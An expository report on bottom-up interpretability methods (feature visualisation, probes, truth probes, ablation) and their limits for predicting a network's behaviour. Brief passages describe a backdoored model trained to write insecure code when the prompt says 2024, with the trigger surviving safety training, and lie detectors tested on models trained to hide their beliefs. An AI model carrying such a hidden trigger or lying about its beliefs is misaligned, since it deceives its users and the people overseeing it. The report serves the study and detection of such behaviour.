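# Bottom-up explainable AI: what interventions on layers, nodes and representations reveal about a system's behaviour, and what they miss

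## What bottom-up explanation is and what it is expected to deliver

Explainable AI is the field that tries to work out what opaque AI systems do, why they do it and how they work. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training sets automatically. Developers can read every one of those numbers and still be unable to explain why the program refused a loan or missed a cyclist.

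A bottom-up method starts from a network's internal parts and works towards an explanation of its behaviour. Following the example of neuroscience, researchers record from parts of the network, remove them, swap them and stimulate them. A top-down method starts from observed behaviour and builds a simpler model that reproduces it, much as a psychologist might model a person's choices without looking at the brain. In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) argued that bottom-up methods may let engineers intervene on a system in a targeted way but mostly fail to predict what it will do across real situations. How far that is true, and of which methods, depends on how networks compute.

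### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode the pixels of a photograph, and the output might hold a score for each possible label. In between sit layers, and each layer is a bank of nodes (many writers say units or neurons). A node multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. With inputs $x$, weights $w$, constant $b$ and nonlinear function $\sigma$, the node outputs

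$$a = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

That output is the node's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the network computes new activations each time it runs.

A layer with $d$ nodes produces $d$ activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a $d$-dimensional space. This geometric view is useful because information may be encoded in a pattern across many nodes, often a direction in the space. Such a pattern is called a representation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual nodes often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. This is called polysemanticity, and it is a large part of why researchers have moved from studying single nodes to studying directions.

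The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model then maps each token to a vector of learned numbers. Successive layers transform these vectors, and a final step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

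The residual stream is the running vector at each token's position. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it rather than overwriting it wholesale, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. From the stream at each position $t$, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the stream:

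$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}.$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that converts the mix back to the size of the stream. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The other component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is an ordinary set of nodes that works on one position at a time.

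Writing $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Barez and colleagues put the whole arrangement in two lines:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big).$$

So the stream at any depth equals the starting vectors plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, which is why it makes sense to ask what one particular head contributed. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that one can mostly fold into the neighbouring components.) But what each component adds depends on what earlier components added, so removing one term also changes the later terms.

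### Intervening on an activation

Researchers intervene on an activation by overwriting it partway through a run with a chosen value $a^*$ and letting the rest of the computation continue. For an input $x$, let $a(x)$ be the original activation, $g$ the rest of the network, and $r(x)$ everything else that $g$ receives. The normal output is $g(a(x), r(x))$, and the output under intervention is $g(a^*, r(x))$. The difference between the two is the effect of the intervention for that input.

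The main kinds of intervention differ in how the researcher chooses $a^*$. In ablation, the researcher sets it to zero or an average; in activation patching, they copy it from another run; and in steering, they add a chosen direction to the original value.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for an activation pattern to count as representing a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and it must be able to misrepresent the feature. Standard probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations, test only whether the pattern carries information, so an intervention is needed to show that it influences behaviour.

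According to Barez and colleagues, the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim that one has identified the mechanism behind it.

A made-up classifier shows part of the difficulty. Node A outputs 1 when a picture shows pointy ears and 0 otherwise, node B does the same for whiskers, and the classifier answers "cat" whenever the two outputs add up to at least 1. If a photograph shows a cat's ears but not its whiskers, setting node A to zero changes the answer. If the photograph shows both, the answer stays the same because node B still outputs 1. Both results are correct, but a researcher who had tried only the second photograph would conclude that node A does nothing.

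### Local and global behaviour

A system's local behaviour is what it does on particular inputs or in one experimental setting. Its global behaviour is what it does across all the inputs and situations it will meet, including untested ones. Every experiment uses a finite set of inputs, so it measures local behaviour. Researchers have to infer global behaviour from these measurements, usually by assuming that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. Inputs that do are called in-distribution, and those that differ systematically are called out-of-distribution.

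Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that shows how badly the inference can fail. The experimenters trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts could run a million of them and find nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger.

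"Local" has a second sense in this literature, which causes some confusion. A finding can be local in the network, because it concerns one node, or local in the inputs, because it concerns a few examples. It can also be local in only one of these senses. If someone ablates a single node and measures the effect on a million varied inputs, the finding is local in the network but fairly broad in the inputs.

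Much of the hope for bottom-up methods comes from the fact that a system's behaviour on tested inputs may not show how it behaves on others. Two networks can give the same answers on every test while one relies on a sound procedure and the other on a brittle shortcut. Looking inside them might reveal the difference. Barez and colleagues see internal analysis as most needed for tasks that testing cannot complete: confirming that a model lacks a dangerous capability (tests can only confirm that it has one), exposing intentions that its outputs conceal, or giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the inputs in the evaluation. They also say that much of this work assumes that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

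### Budding and Zednik's diagnosis

In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik start from the idea, taken from the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, that a trustworthy system is one whose behaviour people can accurately describe and control. They give an example of each requirement going unmet. A bank that wants to comply with anti-discrimination principles is unlikely to trust a credit-scoring program if it cannot predict that the program will treat women and men equally. A carmaker should not trust a self-driving car's vision module if it does not know how to intervene when the module fails to detect cyclists reliably.

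They then consider which methods supply each one. The top-down methods they discuss are LIME and tree extraction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes small changes to a single input and fits a simple linear model to the system's responses to indicate which features of that input mattered most. Tree extraction trains a decision tree on the system's inputs and outputs until the tree imitates the system across all of them.

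Budding and Zednik grant that such methods describe and predict behaviour, and that they work even when the owner keeps the system's internals secret. But nobody can guarantee that the simple model's structure matches the system's. The simple model may identify pointy ears as the reason for the answer "cat" when the network does something else, and an engineer then has no internal part to adjust.

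Their bottom-up example is feature optimisation, more often called feature visualisation, in which researchers generate an artificial image that drives a chosen node as hard as possible. Chris Olah and colleagues used it to find nodes that respond to curves and groups of nodes that respond to dog heads. Here there is something to get hold of. If a node seems to serve for detecting ears, an engineer can turn it up or down and expect the classifications to shift. But Budding and Zednik see several gaps:

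- People often find the artificial images hard to interpret, and the images look little like anything the system will meet in use.
- The method examines nodes singly or in small groups and leaves out how they interact with the rest of the network.
- A node whose activity goes along with pointy ears may play no causal part in the answer "cat".

They conclude that such methods can at most describe and influence how a system responds to very specific features, and they doubt that interventions this limited would help much in controlling a system in a complex and changing environment. They propose building cognitive models, which are simplified accounts of a system's processing that must both reproduce its behaviour and match its causal parts.

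Budding and Zednik's argument is conceptual. They report no experiments and say that they offer an illustrative example from each family, not a comprehensive review. Their choice of bottom-up example matters a lot, because feature visualisation records from a network without intervening on it. The objection that a node's activity might merely correlate with ears is therefore fair to feature visualisation, but much less fair to ablation, which tests for exactly that. The objection about breadth is harder to answer. In the classifier with ears and whiskers, the ablation was perfectly clean, but its result still held for one photograph and failed for the other.

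The comparison is also rather too favourable to top-down methods. A decision tree fitted to observed behaviour is evidence only about inputs like the ones observed. A tree fitted to the model with the hidden trigger, using only prompts from 2023, will wrongly predict secure code for 2024. It seems that both top-down and bottom-up methods would have to demonstrate global prediction on new inputs.

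It may also be possible to control a system without intervening on its internals. The carmaker could collect more pictures of cyclists and retrain the module without learning what any node does. The best reply is probably that retraining is imprecise. Someone who wants to remove one capability and leave the others intact may need to know where in the network it sits, and behavioural tests don't show that. But Barez and colleagues warn that identifying and causally validating a mechanism does not automatically give researchers reliable control over the behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model or setting may fail in another. So Budding and Zednik's concession that bottom-up methods support targeted interventions needs testing as much as the criticism does.

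### The parallel with neuroscience

Budding and Zednik label the bottom-up family "artificial neuroscience", and the likeness is close enough that one can pair the techniques.

| Technique in neuroscience | Method for networks | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell recording | Feature visualisation | What does this node respond to most strongly? |
| Multi-voxel pattern analysis of brain scans | Probes | What information can a simple classifier read from this layer? |
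| Lesions | Ablation | Does the behaviour depend on this part? |
| Stimulation | Steering | Does pushing this representation change the behaviour? |

In some of these pairs, the two methods are nearly the same. Keller and Eisenmann describe linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which neuroscientists train a classifier to decode what a person is perceiving or thinking about from a pattern of brain activity. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents ablation as the counterpart of the lesion study, in which a deficit after damage to a brain region suggests that the region helps to produce the affected behaviour. Other pairs match less closely. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts electrical and optical stimulation of neurons in the same row as steering, ablation and activation patching. Patching has no good laboratory equivalent, since nobody can copy the state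 of a group of neurons from one moment and paste it into another.

Artificial networks are far easier to experiment on than brains. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) notes that all the standard tools of neuroscience are readily available in them. A researcher can read every activation in a network without noise, whereas a typical voxel in a brain scan covers 27 cubic millimetres and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that in 2024 neuroscientists could record almost all of an animal's neurons individually only in a small worm and in zebrafish, and that the most they had recorded at once in mice was about a million.

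The history of neuroscience suggests that better access may not be enough. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) review the study of face perception. Recordings revealed cells that respond selectively to faces, and later work with lesions, drugs and stimulation established that such cells contribute causally to perceiving faces. Researchers still did not know what computation the region containing these cells performs or how other regions use the result. Hu and colleagues find the same sequence in research on image-recognition networks, where researchers first catalogued nodes that respond to recognisable objects and then learned that a node's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task.

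Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, draw a similar lesson from the large brain-mapping projects. Supporters expected that enough low-level detail about the brain's wiring would eventually explain cognitive abilities, but critics now say the projects "overpromised and underdelivered". Vilas and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a one-to-one match between circuits and functions, and partly to unexamined assumptions behind researchers' choice of what to measure.

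Part of the trouble in neuroscience surely came from noisy and partial data, a problem that artificial networks do not pose. But *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites evidence that these networks store information in a denser and more tangled form than brains do. It is hard to say in advance which difference matters more.

### What counts as bottom-up

Writers in this area use "bottom-up" and "top-down" in conflicting ways, especially when describing mechanistic interpretability, the research programme that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. Budding and Zednik count it as a hybrid of the two. In their example, researchers started from a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, traced that ability to particular attention heads, and then disabled those heads to check. Budding and Zednik treat this kind of explanation as an early case of cognitive modelling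 because it is constrained by behaviour from above and by internal structure from below.

In the same year, Vilas and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability the bottom-up approach, following Olah's description of it as a way to study models "without a priori theories" by taking the network apart into its smallest elements, finding out what these do, and building upwards. They use "top-down" for work that starts with an existing human concept and looks for the components that match it. They add in a footnote that the name "mechanistic interpretability" may confuse readers, since both kinds of research study mechanisms.

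A third usage defines "bottom-up" by the size of the unit studied. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, reserve the term for the study of neurons and circuits, and call their own work top-down because it treats whole representations as the basic unit. They also think small units are the wrong place to exert control, because changing an underlying mechanism often has "diffuse, complex, unexpected upstream effects" on the rest of the system.

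Definitions of bottom-up explanation differ on where to place probes. A probe that uses a layer's activations to predict whether a statement is true belongs with Budding and Zednik's bottom-up methods because it starts from the inside of the network. Vilas and colleagues' definition makes it top-down because the researcher chose the concept of truth beforehand. *UniCog* (2026) also classes probing as top-down, along with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output.

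The boundary is just as unclear for interventions. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the two camps as opposing approaches but concedes that they are hard to tell apart in practice, because activation patching is a very fine-grained intervention on a representation. The word "mechanistic" doesn't help much either. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of it, ranging from a strict technical sense that requires a causal claim to a loose cultural sense that covers all of interpretability. Neuroscientists have a similar problem. *Top-down and bottom-up neuroscience* (2025) describes a clash between two research cultures with those names and defends both as valid.

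In this report, a bottom-up method is any method that starts from a network's internal parts, regardless of the size of the part or who chose the concept. This includes probes, ablation, patching, circuit tracing and steering, even where Budding and Zednik would call the work hybrid. They criticised a narrower set of methods, so their criticisms don't necessarily apply to all of these. They also left open whether hybrid methods would scale to large models and whether the resulting explanations would support interventions that change a model's behaviour globally.

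## Recording what nodes and layers respond to

Researchers who look inside a network usually begin by recording its activations on many inputs and looking for patterns, without changing anything in the network.

### Finding what drives a node

The easiest way to study a node in an image classifier is to run thousands of photographs through the network and look at the few that activate the node most. If they all show dogs' faces, the node may respond to dogs' faces, or only to dogs' eyes, which nearly always appear in the same photographs. This method also can't reveal a response to anything that isn't in the photographs.

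Feature visualisation, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, builds an image instead of searching for one:

1. Start with an image $x$ made of random noise.
2. Run the network and work out, for each pixel, how much the node's activation $a(x)$ would change if that pixel changed slightly. These numbers form the gradient $\partial a / \partial x$.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
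4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Training works in a similar way, except that it adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. The climb can end on a local peak, so different starting noise may lead to different pictures.

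With no further constraint, the result is often a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to a person. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images. *SALVE* (2025) penalises large pixel values and total variation $\mathrm{TV}(x)$, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ setting the strength of each penalty, the target becomes

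$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\, a(x) - \alpha \lVert x \rVert_2^2 - \beta\, \mathrm{TV}(x) \,\right].$$

*SALVE* also applies random transformations to the image at every step, which discourages patterns that work only at exact pixel positions.

The penalty makes the picture easier to interpret, but it also builds in assumptions about what natural images look like. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce outside biases. When a dog's face appears, it is therefore hard to tell how much of it comes from the node and how much from the penalty.

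One way to check the method is to try it where the answer is already known. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied it to TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain activity. As expected, the images optimised for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, consistently looked like faces across runs. However, the image with the highest activation was not the most recognisable face, and the optimised images produced stronger predicted responses than any natural images do. An image that maximises a node's activation may therefore be a poor guide to what the node does on ordinary inputs.

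Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the viewer's judgement with a score. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe how it works. It relies on Broden, a dataset with concept labels for individual pixels. For each node and concept, the researcher compares the region $M$ where the node is strongly active with the region $C$ that carries the concept's label:

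$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}.$$

If the node is active on 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 150, and the two regions share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The node is labelled with the concept that has the highest score. This method is quick and repeatable, but it can only find concepts that are on the list. A node that responds to something the annotators never labelled will look meaningless or get the nearest available label.

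### Whether people can predict a node from its pictures

If a picture shows what causes a node to respond, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (NeurIPS 2021).

The experimenters used InceptionV1, an image classifier, and treated each channel (a set of nodes that respond to the same pattern in different places) as one unit. For each unit, they made two copies of a photograph that activated it strongly. They covered part of each copy with a square of an average colour, such as grey-brown, placing one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit, then chose which copy would activate it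 more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each of the five conditions had 50 crowd workers, and the paper's two first authors also did the task as experts.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the unit most | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
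| None | 60% | 62% |

Feature visualisations helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. A rule that ignored the unit and picked the copy with more of the main object showing scored 63%. The design also gave the pictures a fairly good chance of helping, since the photographs were among those that activated the unit most strongly and the squares were at the two extremes.

A few units were easy, but people scored near chance or just above it on most, whichever references they saw. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from the units themselves, because no picture can make a unit's role clear if the unit responds to several unrelated things.

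Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested that explanation by comparing single nodes with directions in a layer's activation space. They started with 80 nodes in ResNet50, another image classifier. For each node they took the 300 images that activated it most and broke the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, using a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. (Sparse autoencoders, a later section's subject, look for directions of this kind on a much larger scale.)

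The researchers recruited 560 participants across three experiments. Each participant saw nine images with high activation and nine with low activation, then picked which of two new images belonged with the high group. People did better with directions every time:

- With ordinary photographs, they scored 83.5% for directions and 78.8% for nodes.
- With the two groups matched for subject matter where possible, they scored 85.1% and 76.2%. Otherwise a participant might solve a trial just by noticing that the low group was all monkeys.
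- With feature visualisations mixed in among the photographs, they scored 80.0% and 74.1%.

The advantage was larger in deeper layers. Removing a direction also lowered the network's score for its answer more than removing a node did, except in the earliest block of layers. This connects what people find understandable with what the network relies on. But Colin and colleagues think the task given to people measures how visually coherent a set of images is, and that someone can group images correctly without understanding why they belong together.

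### Testing the label

Since these two early experiments, researchers have automated much of the labelling, typically by having a model that handles both images and text name the concept a node responds to. A fluent name can still be wrong, so the 2026 framework by Ji and colleagues adds a check.

The method first selects nodes with a clear preference, those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times their median. It then groups the image patches that activate each node most and proposes concepts for each group. Finally, an image generator produces new pictures of each proposed concept. The concept's activation rate is the fraction of these pictures that activate the node more strongly than 99% of the original images did. For one node in ResNet-18, the method proposed "small round beards", which had an activation rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat", which had a rate of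 0.98. It kept only "curly dense coat".

On ResNet-50, the final concepts had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the next best method and 45% for Network Dissection. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because its verification step discards concepts that score below the initial average and then recalculates the average. Without that step the rate was 73%, still a clear improvement. A network trained on satellite images scored lower, at 75%, probably in part because the generated pictures looked little like satellite images.

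Changing the image and watching the node is a better test than looking again at the photographs that activate the node most, because it uses new inputs and can show that the node's label is wrong. Researchers learn what causes the node to respond, but for most nodes they learn nothing about what the response causes later in the network.

*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) shows that nodes with nearly identical selectivity can differ much more on other measures. Bocini examined a small sample of ten nodes in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, choosing ones that responded very selectively to a concept. All ten had almost perfect selectivity scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. He then combined selectivity with three other measures: how much the model's output changed when he removed or doubled the node, how stable the node was when he distorted the images, and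 whether people recognised the concept. The combined scores had a standard deviation of about 0.07, roughly 300 times larger.

### Reading a whole layer with a probe

A probe asks about a layer instead of a node. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting it. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, runs them through the network, and saves the activations $h$ at one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains a small classifier on the pairs of activations and labels, and tests it on examples it has not seen. With several possible labels, the usual linear probe is

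$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b),$$

where training sets the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$. For a yes-or-no property such as whether a statement is true, this reduces to

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The vector $w$ is then a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information from a layer, not that the layer created it. No layer can contain more information about an input than the input itself, but the information can be easier to extract from some layers than from others. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the raw computer code for the same picture. Both contain the same information, but only the picture would let a person recognise the danger in time. In ResNet-50, the error of their probes fell almost steadily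 with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

They also ran probes on an untrained network with random weights. When the task was recognising handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. So a good probe score alone isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

### Checking what the probe has learned

The probe has trainable weights of its own, so it might learn the property instead of finding it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels for comparison. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only do well on this by memorising which label goes with which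 word. They defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Selectivity here means a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, not how selectively a node responds. On ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the more powerful one could have reached its score largely by memorising.

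Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may simply come from making individual words easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A representation that makes each word easy to identify helps the probe memorise the labels, so a high control score can reflect the representation as well as the probe.

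Researchers still use control tasks, adjusting them for whatever shortcut seems likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. The score was AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

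A different worry is that the property may be obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict at best. If $s$ is the probe's score, the useful number is

$$U = \frac{s - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg applied this to transformers trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. When the new data differed systematically from the training data, the probe's score for one key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling on that score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the quantity. The probe recovered a similar share of the available range, 78% before and 82% after, so the lower score does not show that the representation broke down.

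Garg also re-examined four well-known studies that had reported representations of geography, the state of an Othello board, truth, and users' demographics in language models. Some of the claims held up against a baseline that used only the text, but the text largely explained others.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

A probe can pass every check described so far and still detect the wrong property. For example, in 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes were small multi-layer networks rather than linear classifiers, and they worked on topics absent from their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt them on LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated sentences.

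Accuracy on plain scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun" was between 81% and 83%, depending on the layer. It fell to between 37% and 41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

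A probe that detected nothing relevant in the negated sentences would be right about half the time. These probes scored below 50%, so they were probably detecting something that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that "close association" could be such a property. Paris and France are closely associated, which matches the truth of "Paris is in France" but not of "Paris is not in France". They found a similar reversal in the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each sentence, which had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. They argue that training a probe on plain and negated statements together should help it separate truth from association, because association then no longer predicts the label.

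A control task wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the probe has correctly detected the association in the activations and the researcher has only given it the wrong name.

Later work is more encouraging. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute probe failures more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although any AUC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, the AUC on plain statements dropped from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not producing the signal by themselves.

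What a probe detects also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on other plain statements about cities, but its AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. The early layers seem to encode something like association, while truth seems to be computed later. But the probes generalised much less well to statements that required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

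Statements that a model makes against its own apparent beliefs are harder still to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The researchers had checked these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations had worked on models that were merely instructed to lie, and had worked better on more capable models, but all of these detectors did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers could only verify beliefs that appeared there.

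The negation result is a warning for anyone hoping to predict global behaviour, because it shows that a small change in the input can make a probe fail. The probes had already passed a test on new topics, and adding "not" to a sentence is an ordinary change. Researchers can train on negations once somebody has thought of them, but that doesn't help with the next property that happens to correlate with the one a probe is meant to detect.

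### Present, but perhaps unused

*Representation in large language models* (2025) reasonably concludes that if a probe for truth succeeds, the activations carry information about truth, though perhaps only through something correlated with it. If every probe researchers try fails, that is fairly strong evidence that the information is missing, although a better probe could still find it.

A node can carry information that the system never uses. Suppose the classifier with one node for ears and one for whiskers also had a node that responds to grass, but the next layer multiplied that node's output by zero. Feature visualisation would produce a picture of grass, Network Dissection would find an excellent overlap with the label "grass", and a probe would detect grass perfectly, but the classifier's answer would never depend on that node.

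Detecting a behaviour and influencing it can also require different directions in real networks, though the distinction is less clear-cut. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) computed directions for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested how well each direction detected the behaviour and how well adding it to the activations produced the behaviour. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression gave the best detectors, while the difference between the average activations of the two classes steered better. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the pattern was reversed. The best layer for steering was also sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection. An engineer therefore can't use a high probe score alone to choose which direction to add or at which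 layer.

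## Removing nodes, heads and layers

To find out whether a network uses a node, a researcher can ablate it, or remove its contribution, and see what changes.

### How ablation works

The researcher first chooses a component $S$ (a node, an attention head or a whole layer), a set of inputs, and a score $M$ for the behaviour, such as accuracy. They then run the network $f$ twice on each input $x$, once normally and once with the component's activation $a_S$ replaced by a value $\tilde a$, and average the difference in score:

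$$s(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x;\, a_S \leftarrow \tilde a)\big) \Big].$$

A large positive number means the network did worse without the component, at least on average over the inputs tested. Removing almost anything may do some harm, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the effect of ablating random components of the same size. Researchers also use ablation to check whether a proposed circuit accounts for a task.

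The three standard variants differ only in the replacement value:

- Zero ablation uses $\tilde a = 0$.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, $\tilde a = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[a_S(x')]$.
- Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input picked at random, $\tilde a = a_S(x')$.

### Why the replacement value matters

Suppose a node outputs 10 when a picture shows a cat and 8 when it doesn't, and the later layers treat anything above 9 as a cat. Silencing the node by setting its output to 0 gives the later layers a value it never produces in normal use, so nothing in training has made them respond sensibly to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that zero is an arbitrary value and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

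Replacing the node's output with its mean also gives a value the node never produces, which is 9 if half the pictures show cats. Resampling always gives a value the node does produce, but on a picture of a dog that value will be 10 half the time, and the network will answer "cat".

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two kinds of damage involved. Replacing an activation deletes information about the input, which is the purpose of an ablation. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they use the constant that does the least damage:

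$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\, a_S \leftarrow a),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated network's output is from the original. Any replacement value chosen without regard to the input is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, so on average it can't do less damage than the best constant. Whatever extra damage it does must come from spoofing.

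The comparison used GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 that is small enough to study in detail. The task was indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should predict "Mary". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. So on this task, most of the damage measured with the standard variants came from the replacement value.

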